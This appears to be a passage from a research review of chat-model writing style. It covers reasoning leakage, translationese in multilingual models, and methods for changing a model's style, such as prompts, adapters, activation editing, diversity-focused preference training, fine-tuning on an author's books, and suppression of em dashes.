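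There is some indirect evidence for leakage. Olmo Think was the only small model in the corpus that writes out its reasoning, and the only small one with effects as large as the commercial models'. Reasoning shorthand can also pass from one model to another, as when student models trained on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, picked up clipped notes such as "Compute product". OpenAI's goblin case showed that a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others.

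Clark and colleagues had to delete leaked reasoning text from the start of three of Kimi K2.5's 70 essays. That was probably a formatting failure, whereas Henderson's suggestion is about finished answers that sound like reasoning.

The small Qwen experiment shows that answers can become compressed without leakage from reasoning, because that model wrote no reasoning and the length penalty changed its answers directly. To test whether leakage also happens, researchers could train two copies of an open reasoning model, one with a length penalty on its reasoning only and one with no length penalty. If the first copy's answers became denser than the second's, the reasoning must have influenced them.

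Claude Opus 5.5 is the best evidence that reasoning doesn't have to make a model's answers worse to read. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) tells users to delete instructions such as "think carefully" because the model already thinks before every reply. Yet in tests where both models had reasoning switched on, Opus 5.5 wrote plainer prose than Opus 5. Either Anthropic found a way to keep the style of the reasoning out of the answer, or reasoning was never the main cause of the dense prose.

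## Why chat models can sound translated in other languages

Chat models can write Swedish, German or Chinese that is grammatically correct but sounds as though someone had translated it from English. This kind of language is known as translationese. Martin Gellerstam described it in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. It can affect one phrase or the structure of a whole sentence, as in two machine translations into Chinese from *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025):

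- In "cats suffer night blindness", a model translated "suffer" as 遭受 (*zāoshòu*). The verb does mean "suffer", but Chinese speakers don't normally use it for having an illness. The natural choice is 患上 (*huànshàng*), "to contract".
- In "Few-shot LLMs still lag behind vanilla fine-tuned models in the task", a model left "in the task" (在任务中) at the end of the sentence, as in English. The corrected version moves it to the front.

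A model that answers a Chinese question in Chinese isn't translating an English text, so its translationese must come from training. Part of it could come from the base model, because most pretraining data is dominated by English. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia et al., 2024) notes that only 8% of the data for Llama 3.1 was declared to be in languages other than English. Much of the web text in smaller languages is itself machine-translated.

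Post-training could also be responsible. Few languages have enough example answers by native speakers, so developers often machine-translate English ones. Preference data may add to the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that AI judges tend to favour machine-translated text over human writing, especially in languages with little data.

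### Measuring an English accent

Guo and colleagues had six chat models describe 3,722 subjects in English, French and Chinese, and compared the results with Wikipedia articles written in each language. They measured differences in vocabulary with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of the human and model texts, and M is their average. The divergence is zero if the frequencies match. If people used two synonyms equally often and a model used only one of them, the divergence would be 0.31 (using base-2 logarithms). Two samples of human text also differ somewhat, so the divergence between them provides a baseline.

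| Vocabulary divergence | Human vs human | Llama 3.1 8B vs human | Qwen2 7B vs human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| French | 24.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| Chinese | 25.9% | 33.3% | 37.1% |

The vocabulary of both Llama and Qwen differed more from human vocabulary in French and Chinese than in English. Qwen's Chinese was less natural than Llama's, although Qwen comes from a Chinese company. Guo and colleagues suspect that synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining is the reason, but they couldn't check.

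For grammar, a program turned each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. It labelled each word with its part of speech, then twice expanded each label to include the labels of neighbouring words. Two sentences count as similar if their trees share many labels. The syntactic divergence is

average similarity within the human text + average similarity within the model's text − 2 × average similarity between the two

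All six models scored far above the human baseline, but they also did in English, so a high score alone doesn't indicate an English accent. Grammatical patterns that are common in English and rare in Chinese are better evidence. The table shows their frequency per 40,000 sequences of words of the same length.

| Pattern | English by people | Chinese by people | Chinese by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
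| Adjective, "and", adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Llama used each of the three patterns at least five times as often as Chinese writers did. The researchers picked these patterns as illustrations, so the differences don't show how strong the accent is overall.

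### Preference training against the accent

Guo and colleagues then tried to reduce the accent with DPO. They took essays and answers from datasets originally written in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English and back. They used the original as the preferred answer and the round-trip translation as the rejected one. Since the two had much the same content, the model being trained should learn mainly from the difference in wording.

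Researchers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 on essays and on questions and answers, using rejected answers from either model. Of the 16 divergence scores, 15 improved, but mostly by very little. Grammatical divergence in Llama's answers to questions fell the most, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Vocabulary divergence in those answers barely changed, from 28.05% to 28.01%. Scores on a test of general knowledge in Chinese rose slightly.

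In one essay about a ping-pong contest, the original Llama wrote 胜利者被宣布出来, "the winner was announced". The sentence is grammatical, but Chinese uses the passive much less than English does, and here it sounds too formal. After training, the model instead wrote that the fastest person won.

The training may have taught the models to prefer human prose over machine prose, and not only to avoid English patterns, because a model had rewritten every rejected answer. Rejected answers that had gone through a language other than English would help separate the two effects.

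### The 2026 study of free generation

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether text that a model writes directly in a language resembles a translation. It covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto.

For each language, they trained a classifier only on human text, half of it originally written in that language and half translated into it by people. The text came from European Parliament debates, except for Pashto. The classifier computes a weighted sum of many surface features, such as the frequency of individual function words and sequences of parts of speech. It was right 87.5% of the time for Pashto and over 99% of the time for every other language.

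The researchers gave each model the opening sentence of a parliamentary statement and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison, they had the same models translate human-written statements from English. The table shows how often the classifier labelled both kinds of text as translated.

| | Written directly | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, German | 60.2% | 100% |
| Llama, German | 37.6% | 100% |
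| Gemini, Spanish | 56.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama, Spanish | 34.7% | 95.3% |

Text the models wrote directly often resembled a translation, but much less consistently than their actual translations did. Even if a model composes internally in something like English and then translates, as some interpretability research suggests, the result differs from an ordinary translation.

Some of the models' English also looked translated, which the influence of English can't explain. When the team retrained the classifiers on speeches by confirmed native speakers, it found little or no translationese in the English text, while the German text still scored 18 to 26 points higher.

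Greek and Pashto had lower rates than German and Spanish, although models are trained on much less Greek and Pashto text. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data may also contain less translated text in these two languages, or that English patterns interfere more with languages that resemble English.

The models' writing resembled translation more in how often it used ordinary words than in its use of strange ones. In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of an original text, and *äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of a translation. The models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* at a rate closer to that of translated texts. A reader is unlikely to notice a missing *auch* in any one sentence.

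A native speaker who judged single German sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated, while the classifier marked 60.2% as translated but judged passages of about 2,000 tokens. The human sample was also tiny, since the reported percentages, such as 28.6% and 37.5%, fit seven or eight sentences per model. The annotators were members of the research team.

A model's writing habits can make its text look more or less translated to the classifier than it really is. For example, Llama's Spanish looked less translated when Google Translate converted it from Llama's English than when Llama wrote directly in Spanish. Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as people or Gemini, and the classifier treats frequent *el* as a sign of translation. The percentages in the table are therefore only a rough guide to how much English influenced the text.

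### How supervised training encourages literal wording

*Lost in Literalism* studies translation rather than free-form answers, but it has the clearest evidence about the role of SFT data. Three expert translators marked unnatural passages in English–Chinese and German–English translations by several models, including GPT-4. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones had significant translationese, meaning that the marked passages made up more than 20% of the document.

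Telling GPT-4 to write naturally didn't reliably help, and in one comparison the share of documents that sounded translated rose from 50% to 53%. Asking it to polish its own translation worked much better, reducing the share from 43% to 25% in another comparison. Li and colleagues concluded that the models could write more naturally but had learned to be literal when asked to translate.

The researchers looked for the source of this habit in a dataset that developers use to train translation models. By the same 20% threshold, 40.4% of the sampled English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones contained significant translationese. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the data, and the translators ranked the resulting models' translations from 1 (best) to 3.

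| Example translations used for SFT | Average rank, English–Chinese | Average rank, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Newly translated by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original, polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

All three models started from the same base, so the differences must come from the examples. GPT-4 wrote both the new translations and the polished ones, so learning from a stronger model can't explain most of the improvement. One German sentence said that some amplifiers *warten mit einer Authentizität auf*, roughly "offer authenticity". The model trained on the original data translated this literally as "wait with an authenticity", while the one trained on polished data wrote "deliver a level of authenticity".

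The team also ranked the examples by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and removed the most unpredictable ones. Removing 20% improved both naturalness and estimated translation quality, but removing too many harmed both. The evidence on naturalness is weaker for filtering than for polishing, because the team used perplexity both to choose the examples and to score the results.

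### Grading translationese with a likelihood ratio

Low perplexity doesn't always mean natural wording, because a literal translation can be very predictable. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found that small models often gave a higher probability to translationese than to an idiomatic Swedish alternative, and did so more often when the prompt included the English original.

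Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, avoid this problem by comparing two models. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on deliberately literal translations and another on idiomatic translations of the same texts. The index for a translation y of a source text x is

T-index(y | x) = ln P_literal(y | x) − ln P_idiomatic(y | x)

If the log-probabilities are −50 and −53, the index is 3, so the first model assigns the translation about 20 times (e³) the probability that the second does. A higher index means more translationese. An unusual topic or genre should lower both log-probabilities by a similar amount and so have little effect on the index. The subtraction matters because even the model trained on idiomatic translations gave higher probabilities to literal ones.

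Trained on a single novel, *Oliver Twist*, the index distinguished literal from idiomatic Chinese translations of other texts more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 79% for German and 82% for French. These figures slightly overstate the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each test set.

Ordinary machine translations are harder to grade, even for people. The best version of the index correlated at 0.42 with translation students' ratings. When five annotators judged which of two versions was more translated, the index matched the majority's choice 84.6% of the time if they were unanimous, but only 57.8% of the time if they split three to two. The index also needs a source text, so it would have to be adapted to grade ordinary chat answers.

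### Translated example answers in Swedish and Norwegian

Two Scandinavian studies come closer to testing how post-training affects a chat model's own language. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) measured whether models gave idiomatic Swedish a higher probability than translationese. For example, "I enjoy drawing" is idiomatically *Jag tycker om att rita*. The literal translation, *Jag njuter av att rita*, uses a direct equivalent of "enjoy" that sounds wrong here.

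An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra Scandinavian pretraining preferred idiomatic wording over an unidiomatic alternative in 82.1% of 134 pairs. After supervised fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish, this fell to 59.7%. Its accuracy on one grammar test hardly changed, going from 98.6% to 98.2%. Two much smaller models fell to chance on idiomatic wording, even though the system that translated their examples had been told to write natural Swedish.

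The study had no control group trained on answers written by Swedish speakers, so the loss may not be due entirely to translation. Kunz points out that the examples were also formal and technical, while many of the idiomatic alternatives are more common in speech. SFT on formal Swedish written by native speakers might have caused part of the loss.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of post-training on the same Norwegian base model. One version learned from machine-translated example answers. The other learned the chat format from 1,000 English examples, then went through reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. Five native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 prompts, and the version trained on its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

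The judge model that scored the trained model's answers wrote poor Norwegian itself. Across eight judges, a judge's fluency had almost no relation to the fluency of the model trained on its scores. This makes sense because the judge scored only the model's own answers, and the model had learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining. An AI judge that prefers translated-sounding text could do more damage in DPO if another model wrote the answers.

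### Separating pretraining from post-training

The Norwegian experiment shows that post-training can change how fluent a model sounds, because both versions had the same base. It doesn't isolate the effect of translated answers, because the versions also differed in training method. A smaller test provides better evidence of that effect: when the team translated the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before the same kind of reinforcement learning, the final score on an automatic measure of fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

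Pretraining may have mattered more. Even the version trained on translated answers beat Mistral Nemo, a general chat model, in 87.5% of comparisons. All three models were built from the same Mistral base, but the two Norwegian ones had extra pretraining on Norwegian. Mistral Nemo's post-training was also different, and its developer hasn't published the details, so this comparison can't establish whether pretraining mattered more.

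Pretraining on translated text can also affect how well a model learns a language, even without post-training. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models from scratch on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. All were worse at predicting native English than a model trained on native English. With the larger training sets, they were also worse at recognising grammatical sentences.

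The studies by Guo and Valentini and their colleagues tested only finished chat models, so they can't show which training stage caused the translationese. Testing a base model and its chat version on the same pairs of idiomatic and translated sentences would be a useful first step. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) made a similar comparison for varieties of English. In all five model families, British English became harder to predict, relative to American English, after post-training.

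A fuller experiment would need two base models that differ only in their pretraining data, one trained mostly on English and the other on much more text by, for example, German writers. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of each model on answers written by native German speakers, and another copy on the same answers translated into English and back. Native speakers would then judge how translated the four models' answers to new questions sound. If the mostly English model still sounded more translated than the other after both were trained on the original answers, that difference would come from pretraining. If training on the back-translated answers made both models sound more translated, that effect would come from post-training.

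## Ways to change a model's style

Users and developers can change a chat model's style at several points, from the prompt to the training data. Verbalized sampling needs only a different prompt. For its goblin repairs, OpenAI removed a reward and filtered training data. Retraining a reward model changes what later training favours, and training on the calibrated dialect pairs changed a model's weights. A prompt takes little work and is easy to undo, but it has to be included every time and works only if the model follows it. Training can change the default, but it takes more work and is more likely to change something else.

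### Asking for fewer "not X but Y" constructions

Boggia tested the easiest method, adding an instruction to the prompt, in Italian. The same three sizes of Claude wrote 72 texts, half from ordinary prompts and half from the same prompts with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid phrasing such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It is not X. It is Y"). The table gives uses of the construction per 10,000 words.

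| Genre | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p-value | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 | About 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 | About 12 |
| Promotional copy | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 | – |

With the instruction, Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction altogether, while Haiku's rate only halved. If the three wrote similar amounts, the averages imply that Haiku's rate was still about 33 in speeches and 52 in essays. Boggia concludes from the averages that the instruction brings the models back to roughly the human rate, but none of the models wrote at that rate. The human rate is also uncertain, because the figure for essays comes from a single author.

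The instruction also named the constructions that the detector counts, so a model could score zero by switching to a similar one, such as "X rather than Y", while correcting itself as often as before.

Banning filler words doesn't seem to harm a model's reasoning. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tested six models on seven reasoning tasks and found that banning neutral filler words helped more than deeper restrictions, such as banning the verb "to be".

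Two other methods work on text the model has already written. Boggia generated six answers to each prompt and kept the one with the fewest corrections, which reduced the average rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Having a model rewrite each draft in affirmative form reduced the rate to zero. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic* describes a Reddit user's tip for doing this by hand, which is to paste Claude's output into a second chatbot and tell it to act as a strict copy editor. Both methods need extra computation for every answer, and Boggia tried them on only two prompts per genre.

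### Training an adapter to remove the habit

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The developer can later detach it or turn its effect up or down. Boggia trained two adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, using pairs of texts in which one had the emphatic correction and the other said the same thing plainly.

The first adapter used DPO on 570 pairs and made the habit slightly worse, raising it from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words, even though it had learned to rank the training pairs correctly. The second used SFT on the plain versions alone, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The second adapter was also larger and had 797 examples, so this isn't a clean comparison of DPO with SFT.

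A rate of 1.7 is well below the human rate, so Boggia tried multiplying the adapter's contribution by a number α between 0 and 1.

| α | Speeches | Promotional copy | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full strength) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At 0.75, the essays match the human rate of about 12, but the construction has already disappeared from the speeches. No setting in the table suits both genres. Each cell is based on only 12 texts, so the jump to 96.0 in promotional copy may be chance. Boggia did not measure whether the adapter changed the meaning of the model's text, which is its main risk.

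### Editing a style direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a style, then amplify it.

To find the direction, they gave a chat model 10,000 harmless instructions twice, once as they were and once with a system prompt that described the style, such as deep pessimism. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations and scaled it to length 1:

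r = average of (h_style − h_neutral), and r̂ = r ÷ ‖r‖

Here h stands for the activations at the last input token. Each layer gives a candidate r̂, and GPT-4 chose the one that produced the best results.

They then edited the weight matrices, W, through which each layer adds to the model's activations:

W′ = W + α · r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The term r̂ᵀW measures how much of a layer's output points along the style direction, and the edit adds α times that amount. If an output has 2 units in that direction and α is 1.2, it ends up with 4.4, while the rest of the output stays the same. Subtracting instead of adding weakens the style. The edit can therefore only strengthen or weaken something the model already represents. This fits Xu and Sheng's finding that the edit works for broad styles but not for a detailed character, such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids.

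The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 judged both columns.

| Method | Quality out of 10 | Answers in the intended style |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Direction edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Direction edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's figures, a system prompt beats the edit on both quality and keeping to the style, although they describe the edit as equal in quality and much better at keeping to the style. The edit kept to the style better only when they combined two styles, such as pessimistic and poetic (95% against 75%). It also takes up no room in the prompt and adds no running time. However, it is sensitive to α. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 only 45% of answers had the intended style.

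The edit slightly reduced accuracy. On six general benchmarks, Llama and a Qwen model each lost between 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, Llama fell from 59.1% to 55.6% and Qwen from 60.2% to 56.8%. Xu and Sheng suspect the edited models are a little more willing to make confident claims they can't support. They didn't try to remove a default habit such as "not X but Y". Boggia suggests doing so by subtracting a direction for the habit, but hasn't tested this.

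### Rewarding rare but good answers

Preference training usually takes a model's highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and its lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO as it is and change only how they choose the pairs. Their method, DivPO, has three steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
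2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good group, and those near the bottom a poor group.
3. The rarest good answer becomes the preferred one, and the most common poor answer the rejected one.

Suppose most of the good story ideas involve a lighthouse keeper and one involves a tax inspector. DivPO trains the model toward the tax inspector idea, even if it scores slightly lower. The researchers measured rarity using the model's own probabilities, word counts or an AI judge.

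In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Diversity here is the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers. It averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO on newly generated answers and 54% after the best version of DivPO. DivPO's diversity was therefore more than six times that of DPO, a difference of 45.6 percentage points, which Lanchantin and colleagues describe as "45.6% more diverse".

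In the second test, the model was asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. The abstract describes this as an increase in "story diversity", although the model only listed keywords. When the original Llama wrote one-paragraph stories from those keywords, the stories had 15% more distinct words than with DPO's keywords, and a score about 2% lower. That is still a useful gain for a small loss, but the study doesn't test how DivPO changes a model's own full-length prose.

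More variety also doesn't mean more natural wording, and a method that rewards rarity may only replace one set of chatbot words with a larger one. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO put "witness" in 11 of 16 lists. DivPO used 58 different words to DPO's 31, but they included "perspicacious", "ethereal" and "enigmatic".

### Training on many valid answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) restores variety through SFT, without a reward. Each training example describes a task and then gives many different answers to it in random order, whereas SFT data usually pairs a prompt with one answer. The answers come from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, collections of poems and random draws of numbers.

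The base model learns to predict only the answers. It has to predict the first one from the description alone, so it does best when its probabilities match the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

The researchers tested the result on 22 tasks that have many correct answers, counting the different valid ones in 100 attempts. Given only a task description, models trained this way averaged 36.7, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary chat versions and 5.8 for the base models. The chat versions mostly gave valid answers but repeated them, and the base models rarely gave valid ones.

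However, the model becomes a worse assistant. It scored lower than the chat versions on standard tests of ability, and on open-ended requests it often ignored details such as "in five words". On one of two sets of such requests, people judged it to give more usable, distinct answers than the other versions. On the other set, it was no better than a base model given four examples.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that chat models are worse than base models at adapting to examples in a prompt. They gave models several answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses, and asked for the next. The chat version was less accurate than its base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. This may be one reason a chat model given samples of someone's writing tends to return to its default style.

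### Fine-tuning on one author's books

The strongest evidence that a chat model can depart from its default style comes from an experiment on literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and 28 trained writers to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing.

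Everyone received the same instructions: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from these instructions alone. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut the author's complete works into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to write each excerpt from its description. They left out the passages it would have to imitate in the test.

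The MFA writers and 516 other readers with college degrees compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, MFA readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, other readers | 51% | 80% |
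| Better written, MFA readers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, other readers | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios make the preference look stronger because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds ratio is (0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74), or about 8.

AI detection rates fell even more sharply. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés seem to explain part of the drop. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detection score and the MFA readers' dislike of it, but afterwards it accounted for almost none.

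These results suggest that a model's default style does not mark the limit of its ability. Post-training had already given GPT-4o the familiar voice, yet modest further training replaced it with prose that trained writers slightly preferred to their own colleagues'. The amount of text by an author made no clear difference, which suggests that the training changed which style the model used more than it taught new skills. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words of raw text.

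The experiment doesn't show that a general assistant could write this well by default. Each fine-tuned copy had one author to imitate and an outline to follow, and 450 words is too short to reveal the repetition that readers notice across many answers. The two conditions also used different authors and models, since only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned. Prompting didn't satisfy the MFA readers even when the model had 20 excerpts to learn from, so users can't necessarily bring out a model's abilities by asking.

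### What happened to the em dash

Developers have said little about how they train style. OpenAI has discussed two efforts to change its models' style without explaining what the training involves. According to Brewster (2026), Sam Altman announced in November 2025 that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress em dashes on request. In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, Romaniuk of OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT uses "not X but Y" too often and says the company is working to broaden the model's repertoire. In the meantime, Romaniuk suggests custom instructions, a kind of prompt.

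The results of changing a model's style are easier to observe than the methods used. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing firm, so the study is also publicity, but the firm has released the articles and counts for others to check. Every model received one fixed prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate people or avoid known habits (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Graphite counts a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers did.

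GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a group of well-known chatbot words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used phrases for saying what something is not, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often.

Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Removing the habits that everyone recognised evidently did not make the prose more human, since Astra's overall choice of words was slightly further from human writing than Sol's.

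These counts can't establish that suppressing one habit creates another, because Sol and Astra differ in far more than their treatment of em dashes. Such an effect is possible, since correcting a reward model for length can increase confidence. The totals also need some caution, because a search through so many phrases will find some by chance, and a phrase can pass the threshold without any reader noticing it.

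Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer em dashes than Opus 5, although Opus 5 had used them about as often as people do. Its overall word choice also moved closer to human writing, as its divergence fell from 0.064 to 0.052. It still had 2,548 tells. The most conspicuous was "this matters", which was 116 times more common in AI text than in the human articles (Dellinger, 2026, *'This Matters': Researchers Identify Thousands of New Tells in AI Writing*).

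The human baseline is changing too. Brewster found that em dashes in top Substack essays rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026, so a model that almost never uses them may soon stand out.

Tests of a later Claude model suggest that readers may not prefer the change either. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis on 900 questions in English. Claude Fable 5.2 used about one em dash in every 20 answers, while its predecessor used 6.4 per answer. Its answers were also 43% shorter, but the rate per word still fell by almost 99%. The new model scored much higher for answering directly, but its estimated win rate was only 25% in comparisons of how natural the two models sounded. Anthropic promised clearer communication at the launch but has not explained which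 change in training removed the dashes.
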